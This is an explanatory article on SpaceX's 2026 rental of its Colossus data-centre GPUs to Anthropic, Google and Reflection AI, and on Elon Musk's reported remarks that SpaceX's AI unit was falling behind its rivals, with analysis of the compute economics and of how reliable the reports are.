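# SpaceX's compute rentals to Anthropic and Google, and Musk's reported criticism of its own AI work

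## What is SpaceX's AI business, and what does it mean to rent out computing power?

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company run by Elon Musk, also develops the Grok AI models. Since May 2026 it has rented out computing power in its AI data centres to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. On 23 November 2026 The New York Times reported that Musk had told staff SpaceX was falling behind its rivals in AI, and that in August he had briefly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". By then the rentals were bringing in billions of dollars a month, according to *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), an account of the Times report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

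"Compute" is an industry term for processing capacity and the systems that keep it running. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, includes specialised processors, networking, storage and power systems under the term. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip designers first made to draw images. Drawing images requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic in far larger amounts.

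### Why AI companies run short

An AI company needs GPUs for training and for inference. Training builds a model. Over weeks or months, the chips run huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers. For a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), that takes tens of thousands of GPUs or more, connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on a single job. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a user asks it something. Each question takes very little compute, but a company that gets a billion questions a day needs a lot, and it can't put off answering them until more chips arrive.

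Inference also uses more computing power per question than it used to. In *S-1/A#1*, an earlier version of its prospectus, SpaceX credits the reasoning models of 2024 with showing that a model gives better answers when it uses more compute to work on a question. A developer can therefore improve its answers by using more chips, even if it has no more users. SpaceX expects this kind of work to keep growing as a share of the total, along with agents, which carry out long tasks on one instruction.

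Supply grows much more slowly. SpaceX names chip manufacturing, data-centre construction and power generation as the constraints. US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year from then until 2025. SpaceX has a reason to stress the power shortage, because it hopes to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight would supply the power. But people without that interest describe the same shortage. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that demand keeps outpacing supply, and cites Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit-rating firm Moody's, who thinks SpaceX can charge a premium to customers that need the capacity immediately.

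### What the customer gets

In a compute rental, one company owns and runs the data centre, and another runs its own software on the chips. Under the contracts SpaceX signed with Anthropic in May 2026, which it calls cloud services agreements, SpaceX supplies about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with ordinary processors, storage and the network connecting them. Anthropic brings its models and data and keeps ownership of both. It isn't buying anything related to Grok, SpaceX's own model, and SpaceX gets no rights in Claude, Anthropic's model. Such a clause would be routine in most rentals, but it matters more here because SpaceX is training a competing model at the same sites.

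Most people who have used cloud computing have used the pay-as-you-go kind, in which a customer starts a machine when it needs one, shuts it down afterwards and pays only for the hours in between. The provider bears the cost of idle machines, but it may not have enough available when a customer wants ten thousand. With reserved capacity, the provider sets chips aside for the customer, which pays a fixed monthly fee whether or not it uses them.

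The May agreements with Anthropic illustrate how much that matters. The full fee was $1.25 billion a month (the two companies have since enlarged the deal). Spread over 325,000 GPUs, that is about $3,850 per GPU per month, or roughly $5.30 per hour, including storage and networking. An hour of work costs Anthropic that much if it keeps every chip busy. If the chips are idle half the time, the bill stays the same, so each useful hour costs about $10.50. A customer therefore has to be fairly sure that it can use the capacity. A company that serves a popular model around the clock, and can use the quiet hours for training, has more reason than most to be confident of that.

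SpaceX gets the same sum whether or not the chips are in use, but it gives up the use of them, so it can't train Grok on a GPU that Anthropic has reserved. In the prospectus, SpaceX said that it had enough capacity for its own models as well, and that the deal's structure would let it reallocate the rented chips to its own projects if it needed them.

Companies such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out GPUs, are known in the industry as neoclouds. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* puts SpaceX's AI unit in that business, which seems right given the contracts it signs. But unlike CoreWeave, SpaceX has its own chatbot competing for the same chips.

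### From xAI to SpaceXSI

SpaceX's AI unit began as a separate company, xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. xAI released the first Grok model that November. In 2024 it built Colossus, its first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, and became known for the speed of the work. It finished the first cluster of chips, though not the whole site, in 122 days, starting from the shell of an existing factory. SpaceX's prospectus compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land, which isn't quite a fair comparison. xAI was faster still at its next site, Colossus II, where the first cluster took 91 days.

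Two mergers followed. xAI took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026. Because Musk already controlled all three companies, SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI and X. Its AI business figures for 2024 and 2025 therefore describe companies that SpaceX didn't own at the time.

SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). It had offered about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in total, a sale Quiroz-Gutierrez calls record-breaking. Musk expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the offering, so new shareholders have little say, and he can in practice decide how SpaceX divides its chips between Grok and paying customers.

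After the merger, xAI became SpaceXAI. On 4 October 2026, Musk posted that he would rename it SpaceXSI, following President Donald Trump's push for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). News stories from different months of 2026 therefore use different names for the same engineers and data centres. "SpaceX's AI unit" covers the unit under all three names.

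### Where the AI unit sits in the accounts

SpaceX reports its results in three segments. Space covers launches for paying customers, with the Falcon rockets, the Dragon capsule and the new Starship. SpaceX books no revenue for launching its own Starlink satellites. Connectivity is mainly Starlink, the satellite internet service, which had about 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. The segment also includes a service for mobile phones and a secure network for the US government. The AI segment was originally everything that came with xAI: the data centres, Grok and X.

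The AI segment has grown since. During the second quarter, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for the maker of Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code with AI. In October, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) listed Cursor among the reasons the segment's revenue had passed Starlink's. SpaceX also renamed the segment Super Intelligence in its third-quarter filing, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (2026).

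SpaceX reports Anthropic's rent in the same segment as Grok subscriptions and X's revenue, and a headline about SpaceX's "AI revenue" normally refers to the total. In the second quarter of 2026, cloud services agreements accounted for $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In 2025, before Anthropic paid any rent, AI was the smallest of SpaceX's three segments, with $3.2 billion of the company's $18.7 billion in revenue. It nevertheless accounted for about 60% of capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips.

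### How big the data centres are

Colossus stands on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis. Colossus II is a group of data centres in Memphis and, across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi. The industry usually measures the size of data centres in watts, because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. In its June prospectus, SpaceX put the combined size of Colossus and Colossus II at about 1.0 gigawatt (a billion watts), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. By the end of that month, the company put it at 1.4 gigawatts.

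The table below combines figures from the prospectus and SiliconANGLE with those that Bavto (2026) compiled from SpaceX's August results presentation. The last two rows are forecasts.

| Date | Installed compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.3 GW | SpaceX |
| Mid-2025 | 0.4 GW | Bavto |
| End of 2025 | 0.8 GW | SpaceX |
| March 2026 | 1.0 GW | SpaceX |
| June 2026 | 1.4 GW | SiliconANGLE |
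| End of 2026 (company guidance) | more than 2 GW | Bavto |
| End of 2027 (Musk) | closer to 10 GW than to 5 GW | Bavto |

Musk's figure for 2027 deserves more doubt than the guidance for 2026. SpaceX's capacity grew 3.5 times in the year to June 2026, which is already very fast. Going from a little over 2 gigawatts to nearly 10 within 2027 would be almost a fivefold increase, from a much larger base. Axios, in *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), describes the aim as "up to" 10 gigawatts, which leaves more room for falling short.

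The original Colossus is now the smaller part of the total. TensorFeed, a minor site whose figures may be unreliable, puts it at roughly 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 GPUs, which would leave about a gigawatt for Colossus II. Those figures give a rough average of 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 1.4 gigawatts would run about a million GPUs. Newer chips tend to draw more power, so the real number in June may well have been lower, though Musk has spoken of adding more than a million AI chips since the first Colossus.

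All of this is installed capacity. SpaceX calls it "nameplate compute draw", and nameplate figures describe the power equipment would use if all of it ran at full load. Actual use is normally lower, because some chips are waiting for data, some are broken and some have no work to do. A data centre also needs electricity for cooling equipment such as pumps and fans. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the whole facility's power to that of the computing equipment. At a ratio of 1.2, a made-up but plausible value, a site whose computers were drawing one gigawatt would need 1.2 gigawatts in total.

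The power a site could deliver is a separate measure, because SpaceX deliberately builds electricity supply and cooling ahead of the chips. For the end of 2027, Bavto lists a tentative goal of 20 gigawatts of this capacity, with about 15 as the realistic figure. Mistaking that capacity for compute would make the AI business seem far bigger than even Musk expects it to be.

Installed compute is the more useful measure for the rentals. A customer on a fixed monthly fee pays for the chips SpaceX sets aside, however much it uses them, so the amount SpaceX can rent out depends on how many chips it has installed and how many it keeps for Grok. IT之家 reports that in November 2026 SpaceX announced plans to add more, spending $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas.

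## What is Musk reported to have told SpaceX's AI staff?

Musk renamed the engineers' chat in August 2026, three months before The New York Times published the name. Between those dates, according to IT之家, SpaceX closed one AI project, moved engineers off another and broke up the team behind its image generator. Musk wrote the words "we can't compete" before those cuts, though someone who first read them in late November could easily take them for his verdict on the cuts. Some retellings make that mistake easier by omitting the date. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026), for example, mentions the renaming without giving a month.

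The date also affects what "sell compute" meant. Google had signed its contract by August but wouldn't start paying until October, so Anthropic was the only one of SpaceX's two big customers paying at the time.

### The engineers' chat

Several hundred engineers from SpaceX's AI unit belonged to the chat. Musk posted data there to show them that the company was behind its competitors, according to IT之家, which has the fullest published account of the Times article. IT之家 doesn't say when he did this or what the data measured, so it's unclear whether he was criticizing test scores, user numbers, revenue or something else.

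He also told some of the engineers to justify their use of expensive GPUs every week in the chat, in front of several hundred colleagues. The pressure seems to have grown after SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and had to show investors that it could make money. IT之家 reports that Musk began paying closer attention to the AI unit's chips around then, and that engineers explained at weekly meetings how they were using them. The meetings and the written reports may have been part of the same exercise.

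The name "Sell compute because we can't compete" didn't last long, though it's unclear from the accounts whether that means minutes or days. Musk also warned staff that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was losing to its competitors could be fired, and called such waste a betrayal of the team.

Another message was about how to measure success. AI developers usually compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Musk told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) contains the longest version of the message. In it, Musk also warns that a company that can't pay for its GPUs will either "go bankrupt" or "become a computer rental company", and ends by telling staff to "Move the needle on revenue." Ehsan doesn't date the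 message, but it probably comes from about the time of the August renaming, which the article describes just after quoting it.

Revenue per GPU is the income a company earns from each chip over a given time. Taken literally, this measure favours renting. SpaceX collects a monthly fee for each chip Anthropic has reserved, but a chip training the next version of Grok earns nothing until SpaceX releases the model and people pay to use it. Even then, it may not earn much if the model is worse than its rivals. Ehsan concludes that, by Musk's own measure, renting is the better use of the chips until Grok catches up.

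Musk probably wasn't asking for that, though it is right as arithmetic. He was writing to engineers, who don't negotiate rental contracts. They could raise revenue by building things that people would pay for, or by giving up chips they weren't using well. IT之家 reported that Musk had begun to take more interest in how SpaceX charges Grok users, which suggests that he wanted the model itself to earn more. He also named renting alongside bankruptcy, as something that happens to a company that can't pay its bills, so he was unlikely to be recommending it.

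### Nicolls on Anthropic

Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceX's AI unit, told staff much the same at a meeting in November. He said SpaceX trails Anthropic, and IT之家 reports that he made the point repeatedly.

Nicolls's remarks are in some ways better evidence than the chat name. He repeated the point throughout a meeting, so he is unlikely to have been joking. He was also speaking about three months later, so the unit's leadership evidently still thought it was behind. And he named a particular competitor, which is SpaceX's largest compute customer.

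But Nicolls had a reason to make the position sound serious. That same month, he announced that he was disbanding the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, SpaceX's image and video generator. In a memo, he said he wanted the unit's structure and resources to match its main business priorities. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* also reports about 60 layoffs, citing its own unnamed sources, so the Times isn't the only source for that part of the story.

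### What each claim rests on

The Times used internal messages its reporters had seen and anonymous interviews. The published accounts don't always make clear which of the two a claim came from. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the sourcing that Ehsan and IT之家 leave out, and the table below draws on all three.

| Claim | Date | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Musk renamed the engineers' chat | August | Internal messages the Times saw |
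| Engineers who wasted GPUs could lose their jobs | Apparently August | Probably the same messages |
| Only revenue per GPU matters for competitiveness | Probably August | A direct quotation, and possibly three anonymous people |
| Musk posted data showing that SpaceX was behind | Unknown | Unclear |
| Some engineers had to justify their GPU use every week | Apparently after the June share sale | Anonymous people, at least for the weekly meetings |
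| Nicolls told staff that SpaceX trails Anthropic | November | Unclear |
| Musk told staff that renting pays better than building Grok | Unknown | Paraphrase only |
| Musk "admitted" that SpaceX can't compete | Articles of 24 and 25 November | Inference by later outlets |

The accounts differ on what the anonymous sources said. According to IT之家, three people familiar with the matter said that SpaceX has rented out capacity since May and earns billions of dollars a month from it. Faisal attributes Musk's remarks about revenue per chip to three people. They are presumably the same three, and they may have confirmed both. The sourcing matters more for the remarks, because company filings describe the rental contracts anyway. But the Times had probably seen the message in writing, because the quotation runs to three full sentences and few people can remember that much word for word.

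The claim that Musk told staff renting pays better than building Grok is less well supported than it looks. IT之家, Ehsan and Faisal all open with it, but none of them quotes him saying it. His closest quoted statement is the revenue-per-GPU message, in which he presents renting as the alternative to going bankrupt. The Times may have had other evidence. Or its reporters may have described two things Musk did believe, that SpaceX is behind and that the rentals bring in a lot of money, and later accounts then combined them.

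The comparison itself may still be correct. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, says under his own name that renting out servers earns SpaceX far more than Grok does, and that it may remain the better use of them in the short term because Grok isn't a leading model. But his opinion isn't evidence of what Musk told his engineers.

Later outlets went further still. In the early hours of 25 November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) said Musk had criticised the company's progress. Twelve hours later, IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) said he had admitted that SpaceX "cannot compete with AI rivals". Faisal and IT之家 also put "admits" in their headlines, but their articles stay closer to the Times report.

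Other details changed as the story was retold. The headline of *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) attributes the threat of dismissal to the billions that Anthropic and Google pay for the same capacity. Musk may well have had that in mind, but according to IT之家, the reason he gave was loyalty to a team that was losing. Kitson reports that SpaceX ended an "AI tutoring programme" in September, but the project was actually a set of animated AI companions, one of which would undress on request.

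### What Musk told other staff in August

On 11 August, SpaceX posted a video on X of a company-wide meeting. Hong (2026) reports in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that Musk told employees SpaceX would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including their work, and that this would make them the model's "parents". He was counting on SpaceX's engineers, whom he ranked among the best in the world, to make Grok more capable. Hong doesn't mention Musk conceding that Grok was behind.

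Musk said at the meeting that AI revenue could pass that of all SpaceX's other businesses as soon as September, and that 10 gigawatts of computing capacity could bring in $300 billion to $500 billion a year. He was judging the AI business by what its hardware earns, much as he did in the message to the engineers. His forecasts also depended heavily on the rentals, which already made up most of the AI segment's revenue. He sounded far more cheerful than in the chat, but SpaceX had been a public company for only two months, and anyone could watch the video, including shareholders.

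Musk was blunter in private when he first spoke to Cursor's whole staff, on or around 15 August, when SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. The Information reported on the talk, citing five anonymous insiders, and Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* summarises its story. Musk told staff that Tesla and SpaceX were "dominant" in their industries, whereas xAI had "fallen behind". He said Grok badly needed to catch up and Cursor was there to help. He also praised Anthropic. The line about not being used to losing is The Information's summary and may not be his exact words.

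He also gave the Cursor staff a reason to keep trying. He expects AI models to become too advanced for people to control, so he thinks SpaceX has to build the technology before other companies do. By that reasoning, renting chips to Anthropic is no substitute for having the best model, however well it pays.

### An admission, a taunt or a joke?

If the chat name was an admission that SpaceX was behind, Musk had already admitted it publicly. In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around", and Bloomberg reported that even xAI's own staff often used Claude for coding; Gizmodo mentions both. In July he said of two Anthropic models, "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable", and added that he had been "clearly wrong", according to *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026).

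The name goes further than that, because a company can be behind and still be able to compete. Read literally, "we can't compete" means that SpaceX had no realistic chance and was selling its computing power for that reason. SpaceX's AI unit did spend part of the summer discussing a lease with Microsoft, which The Information takes as a sign of how fully Musk had embraced the business. But in the same month SpaceX completed its $60 billion acquisition of Cursor, which he described to the people there as a way to catch up. He had also defended his AI effort in May, when the prospectus revealed Anthropic's rent and people began to doubt that he was still serious about Grok. "I will never give up. Never," he wrote on X, as quoted in The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. The Cursor purchase is stronger evidence of his commitment than the post, since a public vow is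 easy to make and he had shares to sell.

The name makes more sense as a taunt than as an announcement of a new strategy. Musk used it in a chat full of the engineers whose job was to make Grok competitive. He was threatening to fire people who wasted chips, and asking some of them to account for theirs every week. In that setting, the name reads as the same warning as the revenue-per-GPU message, that unless they improve, SpaceX will become a company that rents out computers because it can't earn enough from its own products. The name was also short-lived, and someone announcing a change of strategy would presumably have left it up or written a memo.

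Still, the evidence for this reading is all circumstantial. None of the accounts reports what Musk wrote just before or after the change, what prompted it, or how the engineers took it. The surrounding messages could show whether this reading is right, and the Times may have seen some of them.

It may also have been a joke. "Compute" and "compete" differ by one letter, which is reason enough to pair them, and people often give group chats silly names for a short time. But if it was a joke, Musk made it while threatening to fire some of the people reading it, and it only works if SpaceX really was behind.

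The remark seems most likely to have been a jokingly worded taunt about a weakness that Musk sincerely believed was real. Headlines saying he admitted SpaceX is behind are therefore fair, and he has said as much under his own name. Headlines saying he admitted it *cannot* compete are based on a few words that he soon took down.

### Since 23 November

Ehsan reports that SpaceX did not comment on the Times story, and neither the company nor Musk seems to have publicly disputed it since. Their silence about the story is slight evidence, though not confirmation, that the quotations are accurate, because Musk has kept posting about the rentals.

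On 28 November, five days after the Times story, Musk replied on X to a user who was comparing Google and Anthropic as customers. He wrote that he wasn't sure which would buy more, but that Google "has expressed interest in renting more compute from us". He showed no sign of embarrassment about renting to rivals. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*, notes that he gave no details and that Google hadn't answered a request for comment, but doesn't mention any reply to the Times.

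On 5 December Musk posted that SpaceX urgently needed to rent outside computing power to run Grok for its users, so that it could devote to training all the Colossus II capacity it hadn't rented out, according to 自由時報's *馬斯克公開急租輝達GB300算力！揭大型GPU叢集租金逆勢上漲* (2026). As far as the Taiwanese newspaper's account shows, the post wasn't a response to the story either, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk had told his engineers in August to stop competing.

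The rise in SpaceX's share price is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the Times report. The shares rose 4.35% on the day the Times published it, and Faisal took this to mean that the market was unbothered. Ehsan points out that most shares rose that day and that the investment bank Jefferies had just recommended buying SpaceX, with a price target of $210.

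## Why did SpaceX start renting its data centres to rivals?

In 2025 Musk's AI company, then still xAI, was using less than half of the computing power at Colossus, and several executives proposed renting out the idle part to recover some of the cost. Musk refused, and changed his mind only in April 2026, when Anthropic asked for capacity, according to IT之家. The Information also describes him as reluctant at first.

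Many articles about the deal mention a much lower figure, 11%, which is for a different measure called "model FLOPs utilisation". This is the share of a chip's maximum calculations per second that goes into the model. The Information got the figure from a person who had seen an internal xAI memo. A chip can run all day and still score low because it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so 11% doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were idle. A researcher at a rival company said that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to get above 40%, which suggests xAI was getting roughly a quarter as much from its hardware as a good competitor would.

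The figure of less than half probably describes idle chips. If it measured utilisation in the technical sense, it would be normal for the industry, and the executives would have had no reason to talk about spare capacity.

At any AI company, chips sometimes sit idle between training runs while researchers study the results. A company whose model has enough users can fill the gaps with inference, but Grok didn't have enough. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said Colossus had capacity that Grok's user base "never grew into", as quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Musk denied that weak demand for Grok had left him with a lot of spare capacity, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. But two weeks after announcing the Anthropic deal, SpaceX acknowledged that it had spare capacity, though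 not that weak demand was the cause. Its prospectus described the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

### Musk's change of mind

Anthropic was an unlikely first tenant, because Musk had attacked it on X three months before SpaceX was renting to it. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that investors had valued it at $380 billion, he called it "evil" and "misanthropic" and said it hated Western civilization (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

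Musk gave two reasons for agreeing to rent to Anthropic. He had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before, asking what they did to make sure Claude was good for humanity, and was impressed. SpaceX had also already moved its own training to Colossus II. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes the two posts giving these reasons and another in which Musk compared the arrangement to SpaceX's launches of competitors' satellites. The precedent is fair, since SpaceX has long sold launches to Starlink's competitors.

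The meetings may well have changed Musk's opinion of Anthropic, but they can't be the main reason he started renting. In 2025 he had rejected renting altogether, and no account suggests that Anthropic was the proposed customer then. He may have expected Grok to need the chips eventually.

Some observers saw the deal as a blow against OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, which Musk was suing at the time. Ben Pouladian, a technology market researcher, joked that the "enemy of my enemy is a compute partner". Musk's dispute with OpenAI may have made the deal more pleasant for him, but it doesn't explain why he signed a similar one a month later with Google, one of the two companies he had founded xAI to challenge.

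### Why Colossus went first

On 6 May Anthropic rented all of the Colossus 1 data centre. The usual technical explanation for the rental is that the site contains several kinds of Nvidia chip. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists H100s, H200s and GB200s. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the GB200 belongs to the newer, faster Blackwell generation. xAI had built the site in a hurry and installed whatever chips it could get.

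Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* puts the mix at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. The numbers come from a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank that SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists as an underwriter of the company's share sale. The bank therefore had an interest in a flattering explanation, and having outgrown the chips is a more flattering reason for SpaceX to rent them out than having too few users.

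The mechanism is real, though. In a large training run, the chips work through the data in steps:

1. Each chip, or small group of chips, takes its own share of the data and runs it through the current version of the model.
2. It works out how the model's parameters should change to give better answers on that share.
3. All the groups combine their results and make the same change to the parameters, so that everyone has an identical model again.
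4. The next step begins.

No group of chips can begin the next step until the slowest group has finished the current one. If a Blackwell chip finishes its share in one second and a Hopper chip takes two, every step takes two seconds, and the Blackwell chip is idle for half that time. This delay recurs many thousands of times in a long run.

At Colossus alone, the waiting shouldn't have wasted much computing capacity, because only about one chip in eleven was a Blackwell and the rest were running at their normal speed. It became a problem when xAI tried to extend training beyond that site. The company had planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus and two newer campuses together, according to Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. The newer campuses contain mostly Blackwell chips, and Wccftech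 counts more than 550,000 of them at Colossus II. In a combined run, most of the chips would therefore have been Blackwells waiting for slower ones.

The table below shows how bad that could be, using the made-up speeds above and ignoring network delays.

| Arrangement | Shares of data per second | Compared with Colossus II alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus alone | 110,000 | 20% |
| Colossus II alone | 550,000 | 100% |
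| Both sites, every chip gets an equal share | 385,000 | 70% |
| Both sites, slower chips get smaller shares | 670,000 | 122% |

If every chip got an equal share of the work, adding 220,000 chips would make the run slower. Engineers can avoid that by giving the older chips less work, but they could gain at most 22% in this example, and they would have to make two very different kinds of hardware finish at the same moment.

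They would also need a very good network between the sites. The newer campuses are more than 10 miles from Colossus, and Ludlow's sources blamed delays on the connection, which the ageing network equipment made worse. At every training step, the sites have to exchange updates for a huge number of model parameters, and if the link has too little bandwidth, every chip at both sites has to wait. The distance itself adds little delay, since light covers 10 miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

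Inference tolerates a mix of old and new chips much better than training does. A finished model fits on a small group of chips, and each group answers its own users' questions without waiting for the others. If the operator builds each group from identical chips, older chips only slow down their own groups. Anthropic wanted Colossus mainly for inference, so it could make good use of a site that was awkward for SpaceX's largest training runs.

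### What the mixed chips don't explain

If Colossus suited Claude's users, it would have suited Grok's too, so SpaceX could have trained at Colossus II and run Grok at Colossus. Perhaps it did some of that. The night before the announcement, the AI unit told developers that it would retire several Grok models in under two weeks, and Willison wondered whether they had been running at Colossus. But with as many users as Anthropic, SpaceX would have needed the whole site for inference. It didn't need Colossus for training because of the chip mix, and it had no other use for the site because Grok had too few users.

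In Ludlow's account, the site didn't work for Grok, but the deal was also a way to earn money from equipment that SpaceX wasn't fully using. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* therefore goes too far in concluding from the Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out the site because it didn't work for Grok, "not because it had surplus capacity".

The larger problem is that SpaceX also rented out Colossus II. When it announced the Anthropic deal, Musk said he would keep that site entirely for Grok and SpaceX's other AI tools, according to eWeek. Willison took that as a reason to doubt that SpaceX was giving up on Grok. Two weeks later, in a prospectus passage that Willison (2026) highlighted, SpaceX disclosed that the agreements covered both sites and that it was training Grok 5, its next major model, at Colossus II. Colossus holds only about two-thirds as many GPUs as Anthropic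 was renting, so the rest must have come from the newer site. Tom Brown, who is in charge of Anthropic's computing, said the company would add GB200s there throughout June.

In June SpaceX also agreed to rent even newer chips, GB300s at Colossus II, to Reflection AI, a startup that develops open models. Reflection was still training its models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), so it presumably wanted the chips for training, the work SpaceX had said it was reserving them for. Since these chips weren't too old or too mixed to train on, the problems at Colossus don't explain well why SpaceX kept renting out compute, though they do explain well which site it rented out first.

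### Anthropic's shortage

Anthropic badly needed computing power in the spring of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling every three months, while growing tenfold means increasing about 1.8 times. By the end of March, Anthropic therefore had something like 70% more demand than it had planned for. Its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by the time of the deal, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

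A company can't build data centres in three months, so Anthropic rationed Claude. Tom's Hardware describes caps on messages, tighter limits at busy times and caps on how long people could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Paying customers and businesses faced limits as well as free users, so Anthropic was in effect turning away people who wanted to pay it more.

On 6 May, the day it announced the SpaceX deal, Anthropic made three changes:

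- It doubled the amount that subscribers could use Claude Code in any five-hour period, on all its paid individual plans and on team and some business plans.
- It stopped lowering the Claude Code limits at peak hours for individual subscribers.
- It raised the limits for developers who build their own products on its Opus models.

All three took effect immediately, although the chips at Colossus were due to arrive over the following month. Anthropic also credited its other recent computing deals for the higher limits. It may have felt able to run its existing chips closer to full capacity because it knew more were coming.

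Several of those other deals were far bigger. Amazon had agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts, and Google and Broadcom another 5, while Colossus offered a little over 0.3. But Amazon expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt ready by the end of 2026, and the Google and Broadcom capacity would only begin to arrive in 2027. SpaceX could deliver within weeks, because it had a finished data centre with chips, power and cooling, and not enough work to fill it. Few other companies could have offered that in April 2026, which helps to explain why Anthropic was willing to rent from SpaceX even though Musk had recently called Anthropic evil.

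### Idle chips and the June share sale

SpaceX had already paid for Colossus, so renting it out was better than leaving it idle as long as the rent exceeded the cost of electricity, staff and repairs. SpaceX also had reason not to wait, because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out. "It's a very good business decision," Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research told Roytburg. He expected the deal to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, well below the $15 billion later disclosed in the prospectus for the two sites together.

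This argument works best for Colossus. SpaceX was still buying chips for Colossus II and could have bought fewer. Its AI segment's capital expenditure was $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025. SpaceX kept buying chips at that rate while renting many of them out, so it was no longer just making the best of an old mistake.

Idle chips also don't explain the timing, because Colossus had plenty of spare capacity in 2025, when Musk said no. By April 2026, he was preparing to take SpaceX public. The company had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 April, and the final version would have to disclose that its AI segment had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $818 million. At the full fee, Anthropic would pay more than four times that revenue every quarter. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said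 the deal would help "shore up" SpaceX's finances before the listing (Krietzberg, 2026, *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*).

Musk didn't need rental income to raise money while xAI was private. Investors put $20 billion into the company as late as January 2026. But buyers of SpaceX shares would compare the AI unit's losses with Starlink's profits and want to know when the spending would pay off.

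Axios adds that the deal let Musk avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down, a loss that a company records when an asset is worth less than its accounts state. A write-down would have been embarrassing just before a share sale. This motive is less certain than the others because it assumes that SpaceX's accountants would otherwise have demanded a write-down.

The deal also let SpaceX describe itself as a cloud company. Analysts told Roytburg that Musk wanted investors to see it as a fourth "hyperscaler", the industry's word for the giant cloud companies, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Google. At the time, investors were paying about twice as much for each dollar of expected profit at those three as at Boeing or Lockheed Martin. If they valued SpaceX like a cloud company instead of an aerospace company, the same profit would support roughly double the share price.

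The comparison with Amazon is weak. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google Cloud's AI work, pointed out that governments and large companies choose a cloud provider partly for where its data centres are and what happens if one of them fails. SpaceX had only its sites around Memphis, which suited a few AI companies that needed enormous numbers of chips in one place. But the pitch could help SpaceX even if investors believed only part of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites Sean Cray of Moody's, who said the rentals showed that the AI segment could make money even if Grok never caught up.

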